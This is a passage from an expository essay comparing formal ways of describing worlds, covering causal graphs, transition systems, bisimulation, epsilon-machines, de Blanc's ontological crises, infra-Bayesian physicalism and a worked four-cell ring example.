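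Jonathan Gorard, Wolfram's collaborator, partly agreed. "We're just kind of fitting things," he said, adding that the purpose was to prepare a systematic search for the right rule. Wolfram replied that a model that yields relativity and the core of quantum mechanics also makes the same precise predictions as those theories, and that he regards anonymous peer review as corrupt. The argument about predictions would be strong if the derivations were complete, but they depend on limits that nobody has shown to exist for a particular rule that matches our world.

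Work on the models continues. *Quantum Gates from Wolfram Model Multiway Rewriting Systems* (2025) represents the basic operations of quantum computers using systems that follow every possible order of updating. The central claim, that the universe can emerge from hypergraph rewriting, remains unproven. Hájek (2026) still posed it as a question in his February 2026 talk *Infrageometry*, although he works at the Wolfram Institute. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) reports a companion study of 500 rules with nontrivial behaviour, none of which approached a smooth continuum. There are infinitely many other rules, but the derivation of Einstein's equations assumes such a continuum, so this result is a more specific problem than the complaints of 2020.

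Wolfram has also suggested that every possible rule runs, which would remove the need to explain why our universe follows a particular one. *Refuting the Metaphysics of Wolfram and Tegmark* (2024) calls this an evasion. A clearer objection is Hutter's point about the Great Programmer, that the bridge rule would still have to pick out our world.

### Causal models in Pearl's sense

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses similar diagrams to predict the effects of interventions. In his causal models, each node is a variable that could take various values, and a function gives its value in terms of the nodes with arrows into it. To intervene on a variable, we set its value by hand, ignore the arrows into it and leave all the other functions as they were. In a Pearl model of (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), setting the first sum to 6 changes the answer from 45 to 54. The causal graph of the actual run contains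 a 5, a 9 and a 45, and doesn't determine what the answer would have been if the first sum had been 6.

A law of nature supplies some of the missing counterfactuals. Gács and Levin's programs generate a net from any starting net, so we can ask what would have happened if the inputs had been 2 and 4. But setting the first sum to 6 while the inputs remain 2 and 3 breaks the law at one event. For a similar reason, 't Hooft denied that Alice could have chosen another filter setting with the same past.

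A world hypothesis needs only the first type of graph, because nothing outside a whole world could intervene in it. A reasoner inside the world can predict what it will observe by comparing the worlds that fit what it has seen so far. Pearl's models become useful when an agent has to choose an action. They then describe a part of the world that the agent can affect from outside.

The arrows alone still don't carry enough information. Under a rule that replaces AA with B, the string AAA can become either BA or AB, but the causal graph is a single event in both cases. The events therefore need labels, such as those on the arrows of Gács and Levin's nets, unless the order itself encodes matter, as Rideout and Sorkin suggest it might. Without either, a bridge rule could not be used to identify a lit lamp.

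## Sets of states with a rule of change

A transition system is a set of states with a rule that says which state follows which. Each state is the condition of the whole world at one moment, so this form brings back the universal "now" that causal graphs avoid. In exchange it is very general, and comes in several versions:

- In a deterministic system, a function f gives each state s exactly one successor, f(s). A history is then s, f(s), f(f(s)) and so on.
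- In a nondeterministic system, a state may have several possible successors, with no probabilities attached.
- A Markov chain adds the probabilities. The chance τ(s, t) that t comes next depends only on the present state s, and for each s these chances add up to 1.
- A phase space with a flow is the continuous version. The phase space contains every possible state, and the flow Fₜ carries each state to the one that holds a time t later. Waiting for s and then for t has the same effect as waiting for s + t.

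A weight bouncing on a spring is a simple case of a flow. Its state is a pair (x, v), the position and the velocity, because a weight passing through the midpoint could be going up or down. In suitable units,

Fₜ(x, v) = (x cos t + v sin t, v cos t − x sin t)

so the state travels round a circle in phase space.

### What a bare state leaves out

Every cellular automaton is also a transition system whose states are whole grids. A five-by-five grid of two-state cells has 2²⁵ states, about 34 million. Listing the successor of each state takes 25 bits per state, or about 839 million bits, whereas a table of the Game of Life's local rule has 512 one-bit entries. A short program can generate the long list, but only by treating the states as grids of cells. The definition of a transition system doesn't include cells, neighbours or distances, so describing the world as one leaves out the structure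 that made its law simple.

A set of states with a rule of change omits how a world divides into parts. For example, consider two worlds that each consist of two lamps. In one, the lamps swap their states at every step. In the other, the left lamp never changes, and the right lamp flips at every step when the left one is lit. Each world has four possible states, two that stay fixed and two that alternate, so the worlds are identical when described this way.

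| Left and right lamp now | Next, if they swap | Next, if left controls right |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 |

Both worlds have two states that never change and two that alternate. If we forget that the states describe lamps, nothing distinguishes the two laws.

### Renaming the states

Two deterministic systems are isomorphic if a one-to-one translation h, from all the states of one onto all the states of the other, turns every step of the first into a step of the second. The condition for conjugate automata is the same, except that it also requires continuity. For the lamps, h can send 00 to 00, 11 to 01, 01 to 10 and 10 to 11. In the swapping world 10 follows 01, and in the other world h(10) = 11 follows h(01) = 10.

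Isomorphism therefore doesn't preserve which part of a world affects which. For a finite reversible world, it preserves only the list of cycle lengths. There are 24 reversible rules on four named states but only five such lists, and the lamps' list is 2, 1, 1. Physicists usually work with phase spaces that also have coordinates and volumes, and a translation has to respect those too.

### Merging states that behave alike

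Isomorphism also separates worlds that no inhabitant could tell apart, such as the lamp that flickers identically in a cycle of two states and a cycle of four. Bisimulation is a looser test that merges them. It needs a label on each state, such as "lit" or "dark". For deterministic systems, a bisimulation is a set R of pairs (s, t), with s from one system and t from the other, such that for every pair in R:

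- s and t have the same label;
- the successors of s and t also form a pair in R.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs them, and in that case their labels agree for ever.

In *Coalgebra, lecture 6*, Rot (2018) turns the definition into a procedure. We start with the two states being compared, check their labels, add the pair of their successors, and continue until two labels disagree or no new pair turns up. Call the states of the longer cycle 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the lamp lit in 2 and 4, and call the states of the shorter cycle D (dark) and L (lit). Starting from (1, D), we get (2, L), (3, D), (4, L) and then (1, D) again. The labels agree every time, so the cycles are bisimilar. If the lamp were dark in state 4, the procedure would have stopped at (4, L). The procedure always finishes on finite systems because there are only finitely many pairs, whereas Kari and Jalonen showed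 that no algorithm can decide conjugacy for automata on infinite grids.

For two states of a nondeterministic system to be equivalent, every step that one can take must have a matching step from the other. For Markov chains, *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) gives the usual definition of equivalence, which sorts the states into classes. Two states in the same class must have the same label and the same total probability of moving into each class.

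This version distinguishes worlds that no observer could tell apart. Suppose a lamp is dark for two steps, shows red or green with equal probability for one step, and then starts again. In a "late" world, the random choice happens as the colour appears. In an "early" world, it happens one step sooner, when the world enters one of two dark states, one of which always leads to red and the other always to green. An observer would collect the same statistics in both worlds. But only the late world has a dark state whose next state is red half the time, so the two are not bisimilar. Someone who thinks that the moment of chance is a real feature of a world will welcome this, but removing all unobservable structure requires a coarser test, such as comparing probability distributions over states instead of single states. *Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2014) takes this approach, and points out that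 a Markov chain then becomes a deterministic system, because each distribution has exactly one successor.

### Minimal automata and epsilon-machines

Merging all the bisimilar states of a deterministic system produces the smallest system with the same behaviour. Computer scientists have shrunk automata this way since the 1950s. These automata read a symbol at each step, and two states can be merged if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. In one of Rot's examples, merging reduces six states to two. Rutten's *Automata and Coinduction (An Exercise in Coalgebra)* restates the classical theory in terms of bisimulation. Computer scientists, modal logicians and set theorists discovered bisimulation independently, according to Sangiorgi's *On the origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2009).

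The physicist James Crutchfield's epsilon-machines apply similar reasoning to a stream of observed symbols whose source is hidden. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, count two pasts as equivalent if

P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

for every possible future. Each class of equivalent pasts is a "causal state", and the epsilon-machine consists of these states and the probabilities of moving between them. The red and green lamp has three causal states: the lamp has just shown a colour, it has been dark for one step since, or it has been dark for two. Red and green belong to the same causal state because the colour has no effect on what comes later. The late and early worlds have the same epsilon-machine.

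Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict the future as well as the entire past does. Any other set of states that predicts equally well can only subdivide the causal states, apart from cases of probability zero, because a state that combined parts of two causal states would mix their different forecasts and so increase the uncertainty. The epsilon-machine is therefore the smallest of the best predictors, and the only one of that size. Size here is the average number of bits needed to specify the current state, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, for the lamp. The proofs assume discrete time and statistics that don't change over time.

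*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) calls the epsilon-machine a process's "effective theory", and *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) uses it to define structure in rows of spins. Epsilon-machines eliminate duplicate hypotheses by describing only what comes through the observation channel, but this removes too much for a theory of worlds. The lighthouse program and the bare loop print the same bits, so they share a two-state epsilon-machine that contains neither the sea nor the tower.

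### Without labels, every world is the same

One might hope to drop the channel and apply bisimulation to the states of the world themselves. This fails for a simple reason. Rutten (2000), in *Universal coalgebra*, notes that the endless system 0 → 1 → 2 → … is bisimilar to a single state that follows itself. The same holds for every deterministic system that never halts:

1. Let S be any set of states, without labels, in which each state s has a successor f(s). Let ∗ be a single state that follows itself.
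2. Let R contain the pair (s, ∗) for every s in S.
3. The successors of s and ∗ are f(s) and ∗. Since f(s) is in S, the pair (f(s), ∗) is also in R.
4. There are no labels to disagree, so R is a bisimulation, and every state in S is bisimilar to ∗.

A frozen grid, the Game of Life and a Newtonian solar system are all the same world by this test. Rot (2018), in *Coalgebra, lecture 1, second part*, compares such a system to a machine with one button and no display. Pressing the button may change something inside, but an observer cannot detect the change. If the machine can break, its states can be distinguished only by the number of presses before it breaks.

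Adding probabilities to the rule of change doesn't stop the states from collapsing into one class. In an unlabelled Markov chain, we can put all the states into a single class, and the probability of moving into that class is always 1. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) excludes this trivial case by assuming at least two different labels. Unlabelled nondeterministic systems also collapse if every state has a successor.

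The choice of labels therefore determines how many different states a world has. For the four-state lamp cycle, the count is as follows.

| What the labels record | States left after merging |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Whether the lamp is lit | 2 |
| Which of the four states it is | 4 |

A world hypothesis has no observation channel to supply the labels, so we can't identify the world from its behaviour alone, and someone has to decide which differences are real. Using a reasoner's observations as labels restores the channel. Isomorphism needs no labels, but it counts the two flickering cycles as rival hypotheses, and the swapping lamps as the same hypothesis as the lamp that controls its neighbour. Labels that record physical facts, such as where the matter is, seem the best choice. However, we can compare two worlds only if the same vocabulary applies to both, and scientific revolutions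 tend to replace the vocabulary.

### De Blanc's maps between an old model and a new one

An agent faces a practical version of this problem when it replaces its model of what the world is made of. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't contain atoms as basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. *Embedded Agency* later listed it among the problems of agents that model the world at several levels. AIXI avoids the problem because its goal concerns only its reward signal, but de Blanc wants agents with goals about the outside world.

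He works with "finite state models". At each step the model receives a motor symbol (the agent's action), moves to a new hidden state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and emits a sensor symbol with a probability that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the transition probabilities, and a matrix A holds the sensor probabilities. The old and new models, numbered 0 and 1, must use the same motor and sensor symbols.

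De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the agent's utility function on the old states, U∘φ is its utility function on the new ones. He also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Predicting in one model should give about the same result as translating to the other model, predicting there and translating back. The two models should also agree about the sensors. He therefore chooses the maps that minimise

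Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from using the approximate probabilities when the others are true, added up over all starting states. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's prose, since the matrices in his printed formula have sizes that don't fit.)

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program improved random starting maps step by step and got stuck in several different local optima. The best result of ten runs was this:

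| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's utility is now 1 in the fifth cell and 0 elsewhere, as one would expect. But this goal is easy to translate. The agent can see the right-hand end in both models, and D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) is zero only if φ matches each end with its counterpart, so the sensors alone are enough. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new fourth cell and about 0.5 to the new third. De Blanc also says that translating a state to the old model and back nearly recovers it, but the new middle cell returns to itself only 27.6% of the time.

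De Blanc presents his criterion as a form of bisimulation, but it is stricter than the ordinary kind. The two-state and four-state lamp cycles are bisimilar, but with a single possible action their best score is 4 bits instead of 0. Translating from two states back to four means guessing between two equally likely states, which adds one bit to the score for each of the four starting points.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. The method therefore can't yet handle his own example of atoms and quantum states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses a related problem using exact linear maps between models of human beliefs, which it connects to translations between ontologies.

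A whole world has no motors or sensors. If we remove the motor and sensor terms from de Blanc's formula, only the transition terms remain, and minimising those is a search for an approximate isomorphism. The swapping lamps and the lamp that controls its neighbour would then get a perfect score.

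## Physical states joined to beliefs about computations

In November 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a proposed solution to the problem of naturalized induction. Their theory uses the outputs of computer programs as a shared vocabulary for comparing worlds, which a bare set of states doesn't provide. Whatever a world is made of, we can ask whether its state depends on what some program outputs.

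### States and outputs

A physicalist hypothesis is a pair (Φ, Θ). Φ is a finite set of physical states, each of which can be a whole history. In an example from Ogren (2025), *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Φ contains all 2^(TN²) possible histories of a two-state cellular automaton that runs for T steps on an N-by-N grid that wraps around at the edges. Each hypothesis may have its own Φ, so one can describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

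Θ is a joint belief about the physical state and the outputs of programs. Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the set of all ways of assigning an output to each program. Three programs that each output one bit have 2³ = 8 possible assignments. Only one assignment is correct, but a reasoner with limited computing power doesn't know which. Programs that never stop are also assigned an output, which causes no problems because nothing in the world could contradict it.

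A reasoner who trusts a calculator expects it to display 63 if 7 × 9 is 63, and 42 if 7 × 9 is 42. Θ consists of such connections between mathematics and physics, which let us say that the calculator is multiplying and that a stone next to it isn't.

### Sets of distributions

Θ is a set of probability distributions, which represents what economists call Knightian uncertainty. Someone who knows nothing about how a coin is weighted can use a set containing every distribution from 0% to 100% heads instead of settling on 50%. The reasoner works out each action's expected loss under every distribution in the set, then chooses the action whose largest expected loss is smallest.

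In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained to Filan (2022) that an agent using a set of distributions is guaranteed to do at least as well as its worst case over the set, provided the set contains the true distribution. Averaging the set into one distribution would be simpler but would lose this guarantee, and a wrong guess about one part of the world can even prevent the agent from learning about another part that is perfectly regular. The difference matters when the agent is too small to describe its whole world.

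Strictly speaking, the members of Θ are "contributions", whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The set is closed and convex, and if it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one.

### When a world runs a program

On this theory, a world runs a program if its physical state would be different had the program's output been different. The dependence can also be partial. Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, the reasoner has no idea which, and the only physical thing is a lamp with these chances:

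| Lamp | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Lit | 30% | 90% | 30% |

The last column adds up to 40%. One can picture a lamp that ignores the program 40% of the time (when it is lit in three cases out of four) and copies the program the other 60% of the time. That reproduces both columns, since 10% + 60% is 70% and 30% + 60% is 90%. Kosoy and Appel prove that in any case with one program and two possible outputs, the greatest probability that the program isn't running is

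1 − d(φ₀, φ₁)

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the distributions of the physical state given each output, and d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. For the lamp, d is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, which leaves 0.4. If the lamp always copied the program, d would be 1 and the program would certainly be running.

The result follows from a general construction, the bridge transform. It turns Θ into a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x), where y is the true assignment of outputs, x is the physical state, and α is the set of assignments that the physical facts leave open. A program is running if all the assignments in α agree on its output. A contribution belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

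1. It gives probability only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s that replaces assignments with other assignments. Replace each y with s(y), delete the triples where s(y) isn't in α, and then ignore α. The result must be in Θ.

Suppose we give 50% to the case where the lamp is lit and the program isn't running, so that α is {0, 1}. Let s turn every output into 0. Nothing needs deleting, and we get a 50% chance of a lit lamp with an output of 0. But Θ allows at most 30% for that, so we can give the original case at most 30%. The same test limits the case where the lamp is dark and the program isn't running to 10%.

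If a single distribution replaces the set, the test fails for every program. Suppose the lamp is unplugged and the reasoner thinks outputs 0 and 1 are equally likely. Changing every output to 0 gives a distribution in which 0 is certain, which isn't the reasoner's 50–50 belief. No distribution that adds up to 1 can then put any weight on the program not running, even though the lamp has nothing to do with the program.

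Certainty has the same effect. Kosoy told a reader that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes. The list of running programs therefore depends partly on what the reasoner already knows, which is awkward for a theory meant to avoid privileging any observer. Kosoy and Appel offer a possible response to investigate. The reasoner is part of the world, so once it has learned a fact about a computation, its memory physically contains that fact, and others who know this can agree that the fact has affected the world. This doesn't obviously cover hypotheses about worlds without the reasoner, where 2 + 2 would still count as running.

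### How an agent finds itself

An agent that knows its own source code can use the same test to predict its observations. The code takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts a red room, the agent considers the program "my code, given a red room" and asks whether the world depends on which hand that program decides to raise. If so, the world is running the agent's code with a red room as input, so the agent should expect to see one.

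This replaces the bridge rule that Hutter added to every world. Filan asked how much work it takes to specify which physical situations go with which programs. Kosoy answered that the prior includes hypotheses with all sorts of connections, and that evidence narrows them down. This answer doesn't include how many bits the right connection needs. If Θ has to specify how a particular brain depends on a particular program, some of the bridge rule's description length may reappear in Θ.

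The theory also doesn't count copies of an agent, so it treats running your code eighty times with a given input the same as running it once. Kosoy defends this by arguing that it is unclear what counts as a copy. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of a program, but they could be moved side by side, or replaced with one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays, and there is no clear point at which two copies become one. The theory does distinguish copies that see different things, because a program with a red room as input and the same program with a green room as input are different computations.

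### Detail that makes no difference

Suppose we add a lampshade to the lamp's world, and the lampshade is red or blue with equal probability whatever the program outputs. There are now four physical states.

| State | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, red shade | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Dark, blue shade | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Lit, red shade | 15% | 45% | 15% |
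| Lit, blue shade | 15% | 45% | 15% |

The last column still adds up to 40%. Kosoy and Appel prove in Proposition 2.11 that the two hypotheses lead to the same conclusions about which computations run and what they output, provided the finer state depends on computations only through the coarser one. This means that if we knew the coarse state, we could fill in the rest without running any more programs. If instead the shade were red whenever the output is 1 and blue whenever it is 0, the columns would no longer overlap and the program would certainly be running.

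This tests for idle structure without relying on an observation channel. Unlike an epsilon-machine, a physicalist hypothesis can distinguish the lighthouse program from the bare loop, because the sea's movement depends on the output of programs that don't affect the loop.

The test doesn't always agree with the earlier definition of unobservable structure. For example, the extra states in the flickering lamp's four-state cycle are idle if Θ doesn't connect them to any program. But if Θ connects them to a program that counts in fours, the longer cycle runs a computation that the two-state cycle doesn't, even though nobody living in that world could see the difference.

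Idle detail still affects the prior. A reasoner with many hypotheses can't combine them directly, because each has its own set of states. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.2 applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states, and then adds up the results:

Σᵢ ζ(i) · pr Br(Θᵢ)

Here ζ(i) is the prior weight of hypothesis i, and pr keeps y and α and drops x. The lamp with the shade and the lamp without it contribute the same belief to this sum, each with its own weight. If the plain lamp takes 20 bits to describe and the shaded lamp 25, the total weight behind that belief is 2⁻²⁰ + 2⁻²⁵, about 3% more than for the plain lamp alone. Adding a thousand variants that contribute the same belief, at 30 bits each, would nearly double the total. So in this theory, hypotheses that agree about computation still count separately.

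The size of the effect depends on the prior, which Kosoy and Appel leave for future work. Kosoy told Filan that one could adapt Solomonoff's prior by using machines that can consult an oracle, with the oracle's answers as the source of Knightian uncertainty.

A reader of the original article asked what Φ contributes, given that the theory discards it before evaluating anything. Kosoy replied that it determines which hypotheses count as simple, but added that it might be unnecessary. One could perhaps put a simplicity prior directly on beliefs about y and α, allowing only those that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. The lampshade would then not be represented, so the shaded and plain lamps would be the same mathematical object. They would get a single weight if the prior weighted objects, but not necessarily if it weighted the programs that describe them. A hypothesis would describe only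 which computations happen in the physical world and how they turn out, rather than describing that world in the usual sense.

### An agent that values gliders

Kosoy and Appel avoid de Blanc's ontological crises by defining an agent's losses on pairs (y, α), which mean the same thing under every hypothesis. The agent cares about which computations are running and what they output, whatever the world consists of.

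Their example is an agent that values gliders in the Game of Life but may live in a universe of quantum fields. Let Tₜ be the program that computes a cell's state t steps ahead from the states of the cells that can affect it. The agent considers finite patches of the history of a Life grid. A patch counts as real if it meets two conditions:

- For every cell in the patch, it also contains all the earlier cells that could have affected that cell. A patch with a three-by-three block at step 2 must include a five-by-five block at step 1 and a seven-by-seven block at step 0.
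- Every assignment in α agrees that Tₜ, applied to the earlier cells, gives the later ones. In other words, the world is running the computation that produces this patch.

Let L(g) be the agent's loss for a complete history g of the grid. The loss for the actual world is then

min over real patches h of ( max over histories g that contain h of L(g) )

The agent is scored on the best patch of the grid that the world computes, and it assumes the worst about the rest. An ordinary computer running the Game of Life would satisfy the agent, because on this view a simulated glider is as good as any other.

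Oddly, once the world has computed one glider, a patch with many widely separated copies of it also counts as real under this definition, because Tₜ doesn't record where on the grid a cell is. The definition is therefore a better fit for an agent that wants certain patterns to occur than for one that wants as many gliders as possible.

Kosoy and Appel would treat Soares's diamond maximiser in the same way, by choosing a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition and valuing the computations that simulate diamonds. They don't yet know how to do this if the theory involves chance. Many people would also object to the result, since someone who wants diamonds doesn't usually want a simulation of them. Filan raised the related case of a quantum world containing a computer that simulates classical physics and a classical world containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. Kosoy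 agreed that the agent's losses can't distinguish the two worlds. Kosoy said one can find this objectionable or liberating, because it removes the question of whether we live in a simulation.

### No world worse than nothing

In the lamp example, 40% was the greatest probability that the program isn't running. Br(Θ) also contains distributions that make this probability 30%, 10% or 0%. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal something that depends on the program. Even if our best theory is about quantum fields, smaller things underneath them could encode any computation.

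Combined with worst-case reasoning, this means that if an agent wants some program not to run, the worst case is always that it runs, whatever the agent does. So the only preferences that can guide the agent are those under which running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

Suppose an agent cares about two experiences, a pleasant red room and a painful green one. The second column gives the losses it would like to use, and the third gives the losses that actually affect its choices. Each loss in the third column is the largest loss among the cases with at least those programs running.

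| Experiences that occur | Intended loss | Effective loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Red room only | 2 | 6 |
| Green room only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The agent is supposed to prefer an empty world to one that contains only pain, but in practice it is indifferent between them. Under the principle, no world can be worse than an empty one. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, and an additional copy of itself never does harm, however miserable the copy is. Kosoy called the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory.

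Kosoy and Appel considered four responses. They found it most plausible that people are not perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary need for them to be. Another response is that the formalism is wrong. A third is that nobody can be sure what follows death, so an agent that seems to prefer death to suffering may actually expect some kind of afterlife. The last is to accept the principle. The appeal to an afterlife is the weakest, because people also judge that it would be better if some distant world of pure suffering had never existed, and that judgment doesn't depend on their own survival.

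### Ogren's revision

Ogren removes the principle by changing the bridge transform, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. He calls the original transform "liberal" and the new one "conservative". The conservative transform starts from Br(Θ) and keeps only the maximal contributions, which are those we can't extend by adding probability or by moving it to larger sets α, where physics settles less about the outputs. It then applies the second condition's replacements to these contributions and adds all mixtures of the results, along with everything smaller. For the lamp, every contribution in the new set whose probabilities add up to 1 gives exactly 40% to the program not running.

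An agent can now be confident that a program isn't running, so it can sensibly want it not to run. It can prefer an empty world to a painful one, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy.

Ogren also defines beliefs about y and α without mentioning Φ, and calls them computationalist hypotheses. They can assign probability only to pairs in which y is in α, and they allow confidence in a program's output only if the program is running. Physical states serve only to produce these hypotheses, and the conservative transform can produce every one of them. This brings the theory closer to Kosoy's suggestion that Φ might be unnecessary.

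The change has a drawback, which Ogren illustrates with a world that has one physical state and two possible computational universes, 1 and 2. Under the conservative transform, a reasoner with no opinion about which universe is correct will conclude that physics has no connection with computation. If the reasoner then becomes certain that 1 is correct, the computation counts as running. Learning a mathematical fact has introduced a possibility that the earlier belief excluded, although nothing physical has changed. The liberal transform avoids this because it never excludes the possibility. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021 and set it aside because they expected that losing this property would interfere with learning.

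Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole, since nobody has yet proved how much a physicalist agent loses while it learns which world it is in. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists other subjects as the current focus of their research group, including how learners exploit the way the world is built from parts. The same page names one possible application of physicalism, a method for getting an AI to learn and act on its user's values, which Kosoy (2023) describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

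## One small world described in several ways

Four cells form a ring. Each is black (B) or white (W). At every step, each cell takes the colour its left neighbour just had, and the first cell takes the colour of the last, so the pattern moves one place to the right. Here are two of the possible histories.

| Step | Two adjacent black cells | Alternating colours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B B W W | B W B W |
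| 1 | W B B W | W B W B |
| 2 | W W B B | B W B W |
| 3 | B W W B | W B W B |
| 4 | B B W W | B W B W |

This world is small enough to count completely in each formalism, and the formalisms disagree about how many versions of it there are.

### Counting the versions

The starting grid determines the whole history, and there are 2⁴ = 16 starting grids. A program that prints the ring cell by cell prints a different string for each starting grid, so there are 16 worlds if worlds are strings.

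If we treat two grids as the same whenever a rotation turns one into the other, six patterns remain.

| Pattern | Starting grids | Black cells | Steps before it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| W W W W | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B W W W | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B B W W | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B W B W | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B B B W | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B B B B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Rotating this ring by one place has the same effect as waiting one step. Someone who believes in absolute positions but thinks a history has no first moment would therefore also count six.

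In a causal graph, an event is one cell at one step. Its colour depends only on the cell to the left one step earlier, so the graph consists of four separate chains, each of a single colour. The graph does not include which chains are side by side, so BBWW and BWBW have isomorphic graphs. Only the number of black chains matters, which leaves five worlds.

That count assumes that we draw arrows only for real dependence. If the rule table listed both the cell and its left neighbour, we might also draw an arrow from each cell to its own next state. The extra arrows connect neighbouring chains, so BBWW and BWBW become different graphs and the count returns to six. The colours are another convention. If "black" and "white" are only names that we may swap, the six patterns reduce to four and the five graphs to three.

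As a transition system, the ring has 16 states arranged in six cycles. If we ignore what the states look like, the cycles differ only in length, which is 1, 2 or 4. Bisimulation without labels ignores even the lengths and treats all 16 states as equivalent. If each state is labelled with its number of black cells, bisimulation distinguishes five kinds of state. If the label is instead the colour of one particular cell, it distinguishes all 16, because that cell shows the whole pattern over four steps.

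The five causal graphs separate BWWW from BBWW and merge BBWW with BWBW, while the three cycle lengths do the reverse. The cycle lengths are therefore not a coarser version of the graphs, and we can't rank the formalisms by how much detail they keep.

| Formalism | What it builds in | What it discards | Two worlds are the same if | Ring worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output string | A first cell, a first moment and a numbering | Which cells are neighbours | The strings match bit for bit | 16 |
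| Cellular automaton | A grid, a local rule and a shared clock | Absolute position | Shifting one grid gives the other | 6 |
| Causal graph with coloured events | Events, colours and dependence | Position, and neighbours that have no effect | Some pairing of events preserves arrows and colours | 5 |
| Transition system | States of the whole world and their order | Cells, colours and distances | Some pairing of states preserves the rule of change | 3 |
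| The same, under unlabelled bisimulation | Whether there is a next state | Everything else | Every step in one has a matching step in the other | 1 |
| Physicalist hypothesis | Links between physical states and program outputs | Detail that depends on no program | They give the same beliefs about which programs run and what they output | 1, if no program's output affects the ring |

### How the prior moves

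If all 16 grids are equally likely, the alternating pattern has a probability of 2/16, or 12.5%, because two grids show it. If the six rotation classes are equally likely, it has 1/6, or about 16.7%. Equal weights for the three cycle lengths raise it to 1/3. With causal graphs we can't ask for its probability at all, only for that of two black chains, which is 1/5. (The 16 grids and the five numbers of black cells are also the cases to which Rudolf Carnap's two measures give equal weight.)

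The choice affects predictions. Suppose a reasoner watches one cell, which is equally likely to be any of the four, and sees white, black, white. Either the ring has one black cell and the next colour is white, or the ring alternates and the next colour is black. If all grids have equal weight, the chance of black is 1/2. If all rotation classes have equal weight, the one-black class divides its 1/6 among four grids, giving each 1/24, while the alternating class divides its 1/6 between two, giving each 1/12. The chance of black is then 2/3.

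### When two theories say the same thing

Philosophers of physics have asked a similar question about whole theories, and *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) reviews their answers. The loosest standard is empirical equivalence, which requires only that two theories make the same predictions wherever they apply. Hans Reichenbach and some other early and mid-twentieth-century philosophers thought this was enough. Philosophers now often treat it as necessary but not sufficient, since two theories can predict the same result for every measurement but differ on what exists.

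In the 1970s Clark Glymour proposed a stricter test, mutual definability. A theory in first-order logic has a vocabulary and some axioms. An explicit definition of a new word p has the form

for all x, p(x) if and only if φ(x)

where φ uses only the old vocabulary. Two theories with separate vocabularies are definitionally equivalent if we can add to each one explicit definitions of the other's words, so that the two enlarged theories prove exactly the same sentences.

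The physicist Max Tegmark applies such tests to single structures. Tegmark (2026), in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, describes four, each broader than the one before, and matches each with an observer who could not tell equivalent structures apart:

- Isomorphism suits an observer who can't see the names of the elements.
- Compositional equivalence suits one who can also use the result of one measurement as the input to another.
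- Computational equivalence suits one who can also check whether two results agree and act on the answer.
- Definitional equivalence suits one who can also search through all the elements.

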